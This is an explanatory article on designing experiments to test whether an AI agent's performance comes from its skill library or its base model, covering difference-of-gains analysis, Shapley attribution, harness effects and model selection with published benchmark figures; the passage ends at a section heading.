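# Testing whether an AI agent's capability comes from its skill library or its base model

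## The parts of an agent and the question the experiment asks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run programs or browse the web over many steps to reach a user's goal. Since late 2025, developers have increasingly equipped agents with written skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference files. Each folder covers one class of tasks, and the agent opens it when a task calls for it. An agent with suitable skills often completes tasks that it fails without them, but this doesn't show whether the know-how is in the skills or the model. If it is in the skills, almost any model that can read them should benefit, whereas if it is mostly in the model, the same skills will do little for a model that lacks the competence to act on them. One way to find out is to give identical skills to a weaker and a stronger model and compare how much each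 improves.

### Base model, harness and skill

The base model is the language model that drives the agent. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout the experiment, so no improvement can come from further training. The model itself only produces text. The harness is the program around it that runs the commands in that text, returns the results, manages the files the agent works on, and controls what enters the model's context, which is the text the model receives at each step. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands are both harnesses, and each can run models from several companies.

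A skill is a folder with written instructions for a class of tasks, and a skill library is the set of skills installed for an agent. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public description of the usual format, requires only one file in the folder, SKILL.md. It opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any format.

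Anthropic's skill for handling PDF documents has these parts:

- SKILL.md holds the main instructions. Its text, Anthropic's *PDF Processing Guide*, consists largely of short code examples for jobs such as merging files, extracting tables and adding watermarks, with a table that matches each job to the best tool. It also contains the sort of warning that people usually learn from a mistake: a common library for creating PDFs prints Unicode subscripts as solid black boxes, because its built-in fonts lack those characters.
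- forms.md holds the procedure for filling in a form.
- reference.md covers advanced features and gives longer examples.
- The scripts folder holds finished Python programs. One reads a PDF and lists its form fields. Another, fill_fillable_fields.py, finds the fields, enters values that the agent supplies in a structured text format and writes out the completed document, as the programmer Simon Willison found in *simonw/claude-skills* (2025) after he had Claude pack its own skill folders into a zip file.

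These files differ in how much the model has to do. Any model that runs the form-filling script with the right values gets the same output. To use the code examples in SKILL.md, the model still has to choose among them, adapt them and notice when the result is wrong.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how the agent loads these files in stages. At startup, the harness places only the name and description of each installed skill in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the user's request. Each skill takes up about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a library of a hundred skills uses roughly 10,000 tokens before any work begins. Suppose a user then asks the agent to fill in a PDF form. The model matches the request to the skill's description and issues a command to read SKILL.md, whose body should stay under 5,000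 tokens according to the specification. SKILL.md points to forms.md for this kind of job, so the model reads that file too, but not reference.md. Finally, it runs the script, and only the script's output enters the context.

In the worked example in Anthropic's documentation page *Why use Skills*, the user wants a PDF's text extracted and summarised, and the agent never opens the form-filling guide. An agent can have a skill without using it, since the skill's contents can help only after the model recognises from a sentence or two of description that the skill applies.

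A skill enters the context only when the task needs it, unlike a long prompt, which is always there. Skills also differ from tools, which perform single operations such as a web search, and from stored records of past events. *SoK*, a survey of skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), classifies them as procedural memory, which is memory of how to do something.

### Where skill libraries came from

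An early library of this kind belonged to Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The model GPT-4 wrote small programs for tasks such as crafting a stone shovel or fighting a zombie, and a second instance of GPT-4 checked whether each task had succeeded. If it had, the system stored the program under a numerical encoding of its description. For later tasks, it retrieved the five programs whose descriptions fitted best. GPT-4's weights never changed, so everything the agent accumulated was stored in the library.

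Two of the tests in that work each cover half of the experiment. To test the library, Wang and colleagues gave the finished version to a different agent, AutoGPT, which had failed all 12 of its attempts at four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it succeeded in 4 of 12. To test the model, they replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 for writing code, and found that GPT-4 obtained 5.7 times as many distinct items in the game as GPT-3.5. They never varied both the library and the model in the same test, so the results do not show whether GPT-3.5 would have gained as much from the library as GPT-4 did.

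The idea spread slowly at first and then very fast. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, traces the idea from stored code through web and software agents to folders built around a SKILL.md file. Of the 124 papers in its main set, 2 date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format on October 16, 2025, and published it as an open standard that December.

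A skill in this format is a set of ordinary files that any compatible harness can offer to whichever model it runs. This makes the experiment practical, because each model can receive exactly the same text. It also makes skills easy to share. Visitors to Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* can install a stranger's skill with one command for use in many different agents, and *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 skills in community collections.

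### The experiment in its smallest form

An arm is one condition of the experiment, such as "no skills" or "with the library". The smallest version has two arms and two base models, and each model attempts the same tasks in both arms. With invented numbers for the share of tasks completed, the results might look like this:

| | No skills | With the library | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
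| Strong model | 60% | 80% | +20 points |

A model's score with no skills installed is its baseline: 30% for the weak model here and 60% for the strong one. Its gain is its score with skills minus its baseline, in percentage points. The experiment estimates the difference of gains, which is the strong model's gain minus the weak model's:

(80 − 60) − (50 − 30) = 0 points

On a simple reading of this result, the skills contain the know-how, because the library improved both models equally. The strong model is still far better overall, but it had that advantage before the library was installed.

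Now change a single cell, so that the weak model completes 32% of the tasks with the library. Its gain falls to 2 points, and the difference of gains rises to 20 − 2 = 18. Both models had the same folders available and only the strong one turned them into completed tasks, so the simple reading puts the know-how in the model. (If the weak model gains more than the strong one, the difference is negative, and the rule again points to the skills.)

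The rule is easy to apply but assumes a lot. It treats a 20-point gain as the same achievement whether a model starts at 30% or 60%, and it assumes that both models opened the skills.

Researchers disagree on the answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stored procedures may partly substitute for a larger model, which is the first reading. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) leans toward the second reading, that skills help models use competence they already have. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) directly compared groups of weaker and stronger models and found no reliable difference between them.

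### Who needs the answer

A company that pays for agents by the task would like to know whether a cheap model with a library can replace an expensive one. The most detailed figures come from Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*. They collected about 500 published skills, had agents generate some 1,000 tasks from them, and ran 19 pairings of model and harness on the tasks with and without the relevant skills. A judge model gave each solution two marks out of 100, one for reaching the goal and one for following the skill's conventions, and the overall score combines them. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 84.1 with skills, at $0.11 per task, while the much larger Opus 4.8 scored 76.6 without them, at $2.66 per task.

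The overall score overstates the cheap model's advantage, because an agent without the skill loses marks for not following conventions that only the skill's author would know to prefer. When only reaching the goal counted, Haiku with skills and Opus without them scored about the same, at 93.0 and 93.3, which is still impressive for Haiku at a twenty-fourth of the price. A buyer could also install the same skills on Opus, which then scored 92.7 overall. How well Haiku does on the buyer's own tasks depends on how much of its performance the skills can provide.

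People who write skills also need the answer, to decide whether to revise a skill or delete it. Anthropic's guidance tells them to test a skill on every model they plan to use, because instructions that suit Opus may lack detail that Haiku needs. A small gain can mean that the model didn't need the skill or that it failed to use it. Shaposhnikov and colleagues observe that when a skill changes little, the model probably behaves as required already, and the author can delete the skill. That is plausible for a model with a high baseline. In their results, however, the smallest gain, 5.5 points, went to Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, which had a baseline of only 32.1 and so had room to improve but failed to use the help. An author who wants to support such a model should spell out the steps or replace them with a script rather than delete the skill.

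The question also matters for judging what an agent could do with skills written by strangers. A developer's tests before release can't cover skills that nobody has written yet. If weak models gain as much from skills as strong ones, a weak model may become able to do a task it can't do today once somebody publishes the right instructions. If only strong models gain, new skills are less likely to overcome a weak model's limits.

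### Why half the table is not enough

The experiment has to test both models without the skill library as well as with it. The gap between their scores with the library equals their gap at baseline plus the difference in how much each gained from the library, so you can't work out either part from the final gap alone.

In the results of Shaposhnikov and colleagues, the gap between GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 shrank from 4.5 points without skills to 3.7 with them. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Flash and its larger sibling V4 Pro grew from 0.7 points to 2.7, because V4 Pro gained more. Yet the paper offers both pairs as examples of skills narrowing the gap between a small model and a large one. Changes of a point or two may be noise, but the scores with skills alone would not have shown even the direction of the change.

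The other shortcut is to test a single model with and without the library. This measures the library's gain for that model, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether a skill works for them. It cannot show whether the know-how is in the library or the model, because the gain depends on the particular pairing of the two. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports that one fixed skill given to six models produced gains from 1.8 to 9.5 points.

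Shaposhnikov and colleagues' results for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Kimi K2.6 provide a sharper case. Both models ran in Claude Code on the same tasks, and their baseline scores were almost identical, at 69.4 and 69.0. Sonnet gained 22.1 points from the skills, while Kimi gained 7.1. Testing only Sonnet would have made the library's effect look about three times as large as testing only Kimi, and neither test alone could have shown how much of the result depended on the model.

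## What each pattern of results would and would not show

Testing whether the know-how is in the skills or in the model requires turning each claim into a prediction about test scores, because no score directly shows where know-how is kept. The smallest version of the experiment has four scores: W₀ and W₁ for the weak model without and with skills, and S₀ and S₁ for the strong model without and with skills.

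### Two slogans as predictions

If the know-how is in the skills, the library should raise the weak and strong models' scores by about the same amount (W₁ − W₀ ≈ S₁ − S₀). A stronger version of this hypothesis predicts that the two models will score about the same with the library (W₁ ≈ S₁). A skill that is a script for the whole task would come close to this result. If the know-how is in the model, the library should help the strong model a lot (S₁ − S₀ is large) and the weak model hardly at all (W₁ − W₀ is close to zero).

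There are two ways to write the difference of gains:

(S₁ − S₀) − (W₁ − W₀) = (S₁ − W₁) − (S₀ − W₀)

The right side is the change in the gap between the models once both have the library, so "skills are worth more to a better model" and "a better model is worth more with skills" are the same finding. A positive difference means that skills and a better model are complements, each adding more when the other is present, and a negative difference means that they are substitutes, each adding less. Neither result shows whether the know-how is in the library or the model.

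On tasks marked pass or fail, the gain from skills is the share of tasks that the model completes only with them, minus the share that it completes only without them. A skill can add to this gain only if the model would fail the task alone, opens the skill, and carries it out. A model may therefore gain nothing because it already knew the procedure, never opened the file, or couldn't follow the instructions. Most of the competing interpretations below arise because the score is the same in all three cases.

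### Equal gains

The simple interpretation of equal gains is that the library gave both models the same know-how. *SkillForgeBench* reports nearly equal gains in the share of requirements met. With skills, Haiku 4.5 rose from 64.3 to 70.0 (5.7 points) and Opus 4.8 from 79.8 to 85.7 (5.9 points).

The best rival explanation for equal gains is that two opposite differences cancelled out. Suppose the two invented models from the smallest version of the experiment, which rose from 30% to 50% and from 60% to 80%, each attempted 100 tasks. The skills might cover 40 of the tasks that the weak model fails alone, and with them it might complete half of those. They might cover only 20 of the strong model's failures, and it might complete all of them. Both models would gain 20 points, but the strong model would be twice as good at turning instructions into results. The weak model would gain as much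 only because the skills covered twice as many of its failures.

In SkillForgeBench, the scoring scale may explain why Opus appeared to gain more from the skills than Haiku did. When only tasks with every requirement met counted, Opus gained 19.2 points and Haiku gained 5.8. The skills helped each model satisfy a similar number of extra requirements, but for Opus those were far more often the last ones missing. Whether the two models gained equally therefore depends on whether the score counts requirements met or tasks completed.

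### Larger gains for the weak model

When skills help a weak model more than a strong one, a simple reading is substitution, meaning the skills contain what the weak model lacks and the strong model already had. In the results of Shaposhnikov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano rose from 63.0 to 81.9 and the full GPT-5.4 from 74.2 to 88.2, so the small model gained about 5 points more.

The strong model may have gained less because it had less room to improve. On the marks for reaching the goal, GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 without any skills, so it could gain at most 8 points, and it gained 4.5. Nano started at 85.3 and gained 8.1. Each model closed about 55% of its distance to 100, which is little evidence that the skills suited one better than the other.

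The pattern also fails at the bottom of the range. Nemotron 3 Super 120B started at an overall score of 48.2 and gained only 8.2 points. Gains in this study are small for the weakest models, larger in the middle and somewhat smaller again near the top, so whether the weaker or stronger model gains more depends on which two models an experimenter compares. Li notes in a survey of changing skill libraries that several studies report larger relative gains for weaker models, though not as a controlled effect, and that rare, specialised skills can invert the pattern. One would expect this inversion if no model knows a rare procedure beforehand, because the stronger model then has as much to learn as the weaker one and is better at applying it.

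Another possible explanation for a weak model's larger gain is that it used the library more. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) studied agents that draw on a library of stored experience while they search for better solutions to a problem. The open model gpt-oss-120b gained more from better library management than two proprietary models did. It also retrieved 6.4 to 7.1 skills per prompt, while gpt-6-sol retrieved 0.5 to 0.6. Over half of the skills it retrieved encouraged trying something new, compared with a quarter for gpt-6-sol. The larger gain could therefore reflect retrieving more than ten times as many skills. The substitution reading still holds if gpt-6-sol retrieved few skills because it needed few, but not if it failed to retrieve skills that would have helped. The retrieval counts can't distinguish between these two cases.

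### Larger gains for the strong model

A larger gain for the strong model is the usual evidence that know-how is in the model. A plausible mechanism is that using instructions well is itself a skill. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) looked for this mechanism in the code that agents wrote to control robots. It compared each line with the expert skills and a general library, and counted unmatched lines as new. Weaker models mostly recombined what the library contained, while stronger ones reused parts of it selectively and wrote new code where the existing behaviour fell short. Kimi K3 used more of the general library beyond the parts in the human solution than any other model, but it wrote little new code and improved by only 7 points. Several models started from similar success rates, so a better first attempt does not explain the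 difference.

But the weak model may not have opened the skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, ran three models on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, first leaving each model to decide which of the supplied skills to load and then instructing it to load them all. The gains below are computed from their pass rates:

| | No skills | Gain, model chooses | Gain, loading forced |
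|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | +15.8 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5% | +11.1 | +20.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | +17.1 | +16.7 |

When the models could choose whether to load skills, Claude gained 4.7 points more than Qwen. When loading was forced, Claude gained 0.7 points less. Most of what Qwen lacked was therefore the habit of opening the skill file, though an experimenter with only the first result would have credited some of the know-how to Claude. The habit may belong partly to the harness, since each model ran in its own. Kimi already loaded skills in 86% of its runs and forcing it to do so changed almost nothing, so its limit was in how it used the text.

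A weak model may also gain little from a skill because the skill's text is incomplete. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that a strong model fills in steps that a skill leaves out, such as inspecting a file first or checking the result, while a weak model skips them. They had the strong model compare its own runs with the weak model's step by step and add the missing steps to the skill, repeating this for up to six rounds. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 15.5% with no skill, 25.5% with Anthropic's original spreadsheet skill and 48.5% with the rewritten one. Rewriting the skill therefore raised the gain from 10 points to 33 without changing the model's weights.

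The result seriously weakens the case for reading a weak model's small gain as a fixed limit of the model, but it doesn't always reverse that conclusion. With a skill rewritten specially for it, GPT-5.4 mini ended only 3.5 points above its baseline, whereas the full GPT-5.4 gained 22.3 points from the same text. The gap between the two models' gains was 17.0 points with the original skill and 18.8 with the rewritten one.

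The rewriting also makes it harder to attribute the capability to either the skill library or the base model, because the missing steps came from comparison with GPT-5.4's own successful runs. The rewriting put know-how from the strong model into the skill folder, where a weaker model could use it. The capability to carry out the same procedure can therefore come from the base model at first and from the library later.

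### No gain for anyone

If neither model improves, the result would not show whether the library contains nothing useful, something that both models already know, or something useful that neither found. Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the skills chosen for the tasks and made the models search a collection of 34,198 others. Claude ended 3.0 points above its baseline, Kimi 2.0 below and Qwen 0.8 below. The same three models had gained between 11 and 17 points from well-matched skills, so they were able to benefit from skills. Claude loaded a skill in only 16% of the runs where it had to search.

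A null result is more informative when a person has picked the right skills beforehand. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark design with no results yet, treats the gain from such curated skills as a bound on what skills can contribute, and attributes the shortfall when the agent has to choose from a library to the difficulty of finding the right skills. The design also guards against two ways a skill can look worthless because the agent already has the procedure from another source. One harness may include better tools than another, so its models need the skills less. An agent with memory of earlier sessions may also have notes on how it solved the task last time.

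A skill with good content can still fail because of its form. SkillsBench (Li et al.) reports that performance improved by 21.5 points on tasks with standard-length skills and by 0.7 points on tasks with comprehensive documentation. The skills differed between tasks, so length may not explain the gap, but a null result for a 50-page manual shouldn't be taken as evidence against a two-page version.

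### Harm to some

Lan and colleagues found that the original skills raised the strong model's score in all five comparisons but lowered the weak model's in six of eight. On the spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 rose from 59.0% to 67.5%, while GPT-5.4 mini fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. The two changes differ by 17 points, and half of that difference comes from the weak model's loss. Reporting only the difference would hide this loss, because it would also be 17 points if the strong model had gained 17 and the weak model had not changed.

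A simple explanation is that the weak model wasn't competent enough to use the skill. It probably didn't ignore the skill, since its results got worse. Lan and colleagues provide more direct evidence of this. They scored how far the weak model's sequence of steps differed from the strong model's, from 0 for identical to 1 for nothing in common. With the original skill, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 0.227 to 0.111. It worked more like the strong model but got worse results, which fits the idea that it adopted an incomplete procedure.

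Another explanation is that the skill is at fault because it replaced a method that worked. In SkillsBench, 13 of 87 tasks got worse with skills when results were averaged over all 18 pairings of model and harness, including the strong ones. Li and colleagues read through the runs and found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better default, or sent the agent to a solver it couldn't debug. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because each task had only 54 runs per condition (three attempts in each of 18 pairings), and the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs.

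### Why joint causes have no unique share

Suppose a weak model scores 10 without skills and 12 with them, and a strong model scores 30 without skills and 60 with them. The strong model with skills scores 50 points higher than the weak model without them, and people who see these results often want to know what fraction of that improvement came from the skills.

If you install the skills first, the weak model's score rises from 10 to 12, and switching to the strong model then raises it to 60, so the skills account for 2 points and the model for 48. If you switch models first, the score rises from 10 to 30, and installing the skills then raises it to 60, so the skills account for 30 points and the model for 20. Both calculations divide the same 50-point gain.

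The order matters because 28 of the 50 points appear only when both changes are present:

50 = 2 (skills alone) + 20 (model alone) + 28 (both together)

Whichever change comes second is credited with the 28. That number is also the difference of gains, 30 − 2, so the amount of credit in dispute equals the quantity that the experiment estimates.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the biologist Richard Lewontin made the general argument about genes and environment, using the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show how much of the wall each man built. The strong model and the skills in the example are like the man mixing mortar and the man laying bricks. The table shows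 what happens when you add or remove either one, but how much of the 50 is due to each has no answer until somebody picks a rule for dividing the joint part.

The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could arrive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, apply it to the rules, examples and scripts inside a single skill. With only two contributors the arithmetic is short:

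- Skills: (2 + 30) / 2 = 16 points
- Model: (20 + 48) / 2 = 34 points

The rule splits the 28 joint points equally. It is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, contributors with identical effects get identical shares, a contributor that never changes the score gets zero, and when two scores are added together, each contributor's share of the sum equals its shares of the two scores added together. Someone dividing a bonus could reasonably use this rule to assign 16 points to the people who wrote the skills and 34 to the people who trained the model.

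The Shapley split is nearly useless for finding out where the know-how is, because the skills' share is the average of the two models' gains, which doesn't show the difference between them. A second table could have the weak model going from 10 to 26 and the strong one from 44 to 60. Both models would gain 16 from the skills, which is the pattern of equal gains, whereas in the first table almost all of the benefit went to the strong model. The split is the same in both tables, with 16 for the skills and 34 for the base model.

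The library's Shapley value of 16 points doesn't help a buyer either. In the first table, the library adds 2 points to the weak model and 30 to the strong one, so neither model's owner would gain 16 by installing it. Shapley values also vary with the tasks. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on two benchmarks. Letting the agent reflect on its answers had a Shapley value of 0.004 on one benchmark and 0.065 on the other, where 1 is perfect accuracy.

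Lewontin adds that any such division depends on which cases are in the sample. The average gain from the library would be 27.2 points with nine models like the strong one and one like the weak one, but 4.8 points with the proportions reversed. The headline figure from SkillsBench, an average gain of 16.6 points, would also change with a different list of models. Lewontin recommends reporting what he calls the norm of reaction, the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment, which here means the score of every model with and without every library.

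He makes one exception, for effects that add, as they do when all models gain equally. The order of the changes then makes no difference, and the shares are meaningful. But he warns that effects that add over a narrow range of cases may interact strongly outside it.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate an effect from a measurable factor that might produce it. Similarly, "strong model" is a label for a high score, and even a complete table of scores would not show whether size, training data or something else lets one model use a skill that another can't.

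### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Papers and vendors often say that skills let small models "catch up". This can mean that both models gain equally, that the weak model with skills matches the strong model without them, or that the gap narrows when both have skills. For each of these claims, published results include a pair of models for which only that claim holds. The Haiku figures are the share of requirements met in SkillForgeBench, and the MiniMax and Grok figures are pass rates from SkillsBench.

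| Weak model | Strong model | Gap without → with skills | The only claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5: 64.3 → 70.0 | Opus 4.8: 79.8 → 85.7 | 15.5 → 15.7 | Equal gains (nearly) |
| MiniMax M2.7: 18.1 → 34.9 | MiniMax M3: 29.7 → 53.0 | 11.6 → 18.1 | Weak with skills matches strong without |
| Grok 4.3: 22.8 → 41.7 | Opus 4.8: 45.7 → 54.1 | 22.9 → 12.4 | Gap narrows |

If both models gain equally from the skill library, the gap between them can't narrow. If the gap closes completely, the weak model with skills must at least match the strong model without them, unless the library harms the strong model. The gap can also narrow without closing while the weak model with skills beats the strong model without them. For example, GPT-5.4 nano with skills beat GPT-5.4 without them by 7.7 points, and the gap between the two models shrank from 11.2 points without skills to 6.3 with them.

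The claim about matching causes the most trouble, because it is the most useful to a buyer and the least relevant to where the know-how is. It holds whenever the weak model's gain is at least as large as the gap between the baselines:

W₁ − W₀ ≥ S₀ − W₀

Comparing a weak model with skills to a strong model without them leaves out S₁, the strong model's score with skills. MiniMax M2.7 started 11.6 points behind M3 and gained 16.8 from the library, so it passed M3's baseline, and it would have done so however much M3 gained from it. SkillsBench cites M2.7's result as evidence that skills can partly compensate for a model's limited capacity. That holds for someone choosing between M2.7 with the library and M3 without it. But M3 gained 23.3 points from the same skills, so skills and model were complements for this pair, and the library widened M3's lead from 11.6 to 18.1 points.

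## Choosing the models and holding everything else fixed

MiniMax M3 gained more from the skills in SkillsBench than M2.7 did. This is evidence about the effect of model strength only if the two models differ mainly in strength and ran under the same conditions. An experimenter therefore has to choose the models carefully and match everything else that could change how much the skills help.

### A ladder or a spread

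A model ladder is a series of models from one developer in order of strength, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. These models probably share much of their training, including how they learned to call tools and follow long instructions, so a difference in how much they gain from the skill library is more likely to come from strength. A spread uses models from several developers, which may differ in training as well as strength.

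Models can also differ in how familiar they are with the skill format. Li and colleagues note that Claude's training covered the Agent Skills specification, which may help Claude models use skills written in that format. If the strong model is Opus and the weak one comes from another company, an experimenter could mistake the effect of this training for an effect of model strength.

The choice of models can reverse the result. In the experiments of Shaposhnikov and colleagues, smaller models gained more from skills than larger ones within the Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini families. But anyone who compared the weak Nemotron models with GPT-5.4 would conclude that skills help strong models more.

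Results from a single ladder may also hold for only one model family. In SkillsBench, stronger Claude models gained less in the OpenHands harness: 13.6 points for Sonnet 4.6, 11.1 for Opus 4.7 and 8.4 for Opus 4.8. In the MiniMax pair, the stronger model gained more. It is safer to use ladders from two or more developers and to compare gains within each family before pooling them.

### Why two models are too few

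Gains can rise with strength and then fall, as they did for Shaposhnikov and colleagues. A stronger model has fewer failures left to fix but is better at using help. Suppose, purely for illustration, that skills never do harm and that a model's chance of turning a failure into a success equals its baseline:

gain = (1 − baseline) × baseline

| Model | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 points |
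| Middle | 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 points |
| Strong | 90% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 points |

The same curve produces three different results, depending on which two models an experimenter tests. The weak and strong models show equal gains. Between the weak and middle models, the stronger one gains more, and between the middle and strong models, the weaker one gains more.

SkillsBench has a real case that looks similar. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 4.1 points from a baseline of 16.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 19.0 from 33.8, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 7.1 from 41.1. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment-management skills, also found no steady relation between a model's strength and its gain. GPT-4.1 gained 40.5 points and the newer GPT-5.4 only 9.1, while Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest baseline, gained 12.5. At least three models are needed to see a bend in the curve, and four or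 five are better because one unusual model could cause a bend among three.

### Ranking strength on a separate test

Gemini 3.5 Flash counts as the strongest of those three Gemini models only because it had the highest baseline score on the tasks used to measure its gain. This is a poor way to rank models, because a model that scores low by chance without skills will look both weaker and more improved by the library than it is.

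The sign of the difference of gains can depend on which model is ranked as stronger. In SkillsBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than V4 Flash, but its baseline was slightly lower, at 26.9% versus 27.5%. Pro gained 23.2 points and Flash gained 17.2, so the difference of gains is +6 points if Pro is the strong model and −6 if Flash is. Ranking the models by baseline would make the sign depend on a gap of 0.6 points.

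A better ranking uses the models' scores without skills on other tasks of the same general kind, and is fixed before anyone sees the gains. The scores should also come from the harness that the experiment will use. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In OpenHands, Claude completed 36 tasks and GPT completed 31. In PI, a harness with only four tools, Claude completed 19 and GPT completed 38. A leaderboard based on one of these harnesses would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order for an experiment in the other.

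### What to hold fixed

Conditions have to match between the two arms for each model and also between the models. A mismatch between arms goes straight into the gain. A mismatch between models is less serious when it raises or lowers a model's score equally with and without skills, because it then cancels out when the baseline is subtracted. It distorts the result when it changes how much the skills help. These are the main things to control:

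- **Harness.** The harness determines which skill descriptions reach the model and what happens after an error. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to a count cited by Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, so the experiment should use one version throughout.
- **Tools.** Besides reducing the need for a skill, a tool can be a problem for one model in particular. In OpenHands, Kimi K3 kept sending edit commands without the required text until the harness stopped the run, which happened 48 times in the experiments of Li, Zhou and colleagues. It avoided the error in a harness with separate tools for writing and editing.
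- **Budgets of steps, tokens and time.** Following a skill can take longer than improvising, so a limit that does no harm in one arm may cause failures in the other. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, describe an exam-scheduling task that DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed in all three runs without skills. With skills, it ran out of time in all three, whereas GPT-5.5 passed every time in the same harness. Limits should be identical in both arms and generous enough that few runs reach them.
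- **Reasoning effort.** This setting controls how much a model thinks before it acts. In SkillsBench, Opus 4.7 ran at "high" in its baseline but at "max" in an extra arm where it wrote its own skills, so the comparison between them mixes two changes. Matching the labels across developers doesn't guarantee equal amounts of thinking either, but running each model at two settings would show whether the result depends on them.
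- **Context length.** SkillsBench lists a context window of 8,000 tokens that drops the oldest text first. A 5,000-token skill would fill more than half of it, and a model that takes many steps could lose the instructions before it finishes.
- **Memory from earlier runs.** Notes from a run with skills can carry the procedure into a later run without them, which raises the baseline and makes the gain look smaller.
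- **Network access.** In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that 71% of DeepSeek and Qwen attempts at software repairs fetched the published fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network, since an agent that can download the answer has little use for a skill.
- **Model version.** A provider may update the model behind a name or send some requests to another model. Li, Zhou and colleagues used each developer's own service and disabled fallbacks, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still handled the images in four of V4 Pro's tasks. Running both arms in the same period reduces the risk that an update falls between them.

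### The same model in two harnesses

SkillsBench ran three of its models in two harnesses each, which shows how much the harness can matter:

| Model | Harness | No skills | With skills | Gain | Runs that opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 | 90% |
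| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | +19.0 | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 | 92% |

All three models gained more from skills in their maker's harness. Opus scored almost the same without skills in both harnesses, so a test without skills would have missed nearly all of the difference. The reasons seem to vary by model. Gemini opened skills far more often in Gemini CLI than in OpenHands, but Opus opened them slightly less often in Claude Code and still gained more there.

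Some of these differences may be chance, and there is evidence that harnesses usually matter little. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software repairs, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as repeating the run. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that scores ranged about five times as widely across models as across harnesses. But both studies compared scores, not gains from skills, and the results for Opus suggest that a model can do equally well in two harnesses without skills and still use skills better in one of them.

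This is why an experimenter shouldn't simply run each model in its maker's harness. Suppose the strong model S runs in harness A and the weak model W in harness B. Writing G for the gain, the measured difference has two parts:

G(S, A) − G(W, B) = [G(S, A) − G(W, A)] + [G(W, A) − G(W, B)]

The first bracket compares the two models in the same harness, as the experiment requires. The second compares two harnesses on the weak model and does not involve the strong model. Separating the two effects requires a run of the weak model W in harness A, which this design leaves out.

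Cheng and colleagues filled in the missing combinations by running three models in three harnesses on the 87 SkillsBench tasks. Each cell gives the pass rate without and with skills, followed by the gain:

| | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.2 → 54.0 (+11.9) | 30.7 → 47.9 (+17.2) | 24.1 → 43.7 (+19.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1 → 44.4 (+10.3) | 35.6 → 50.2 (+14.6) | 36.4 → 48.3 (+11.9) |
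| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3 → 6.9 (+4.6) | 3.4 → 17.2 (+13.8) | 13.4 → 24.5 (+11.1) |

In Codex, GPT gained 7.3 points more from skills than Qwen did. Comparing GPT in Codex with Qwen in OpenCode, where each scored highest with skills, makes their gains look nearly equal, at 11.9 and 11.1 points. The difference shrinks to 0.8 points because Qwen gained 6.5 points more in OpenCode than in Codex.

### SkillBuffBench's crossed design

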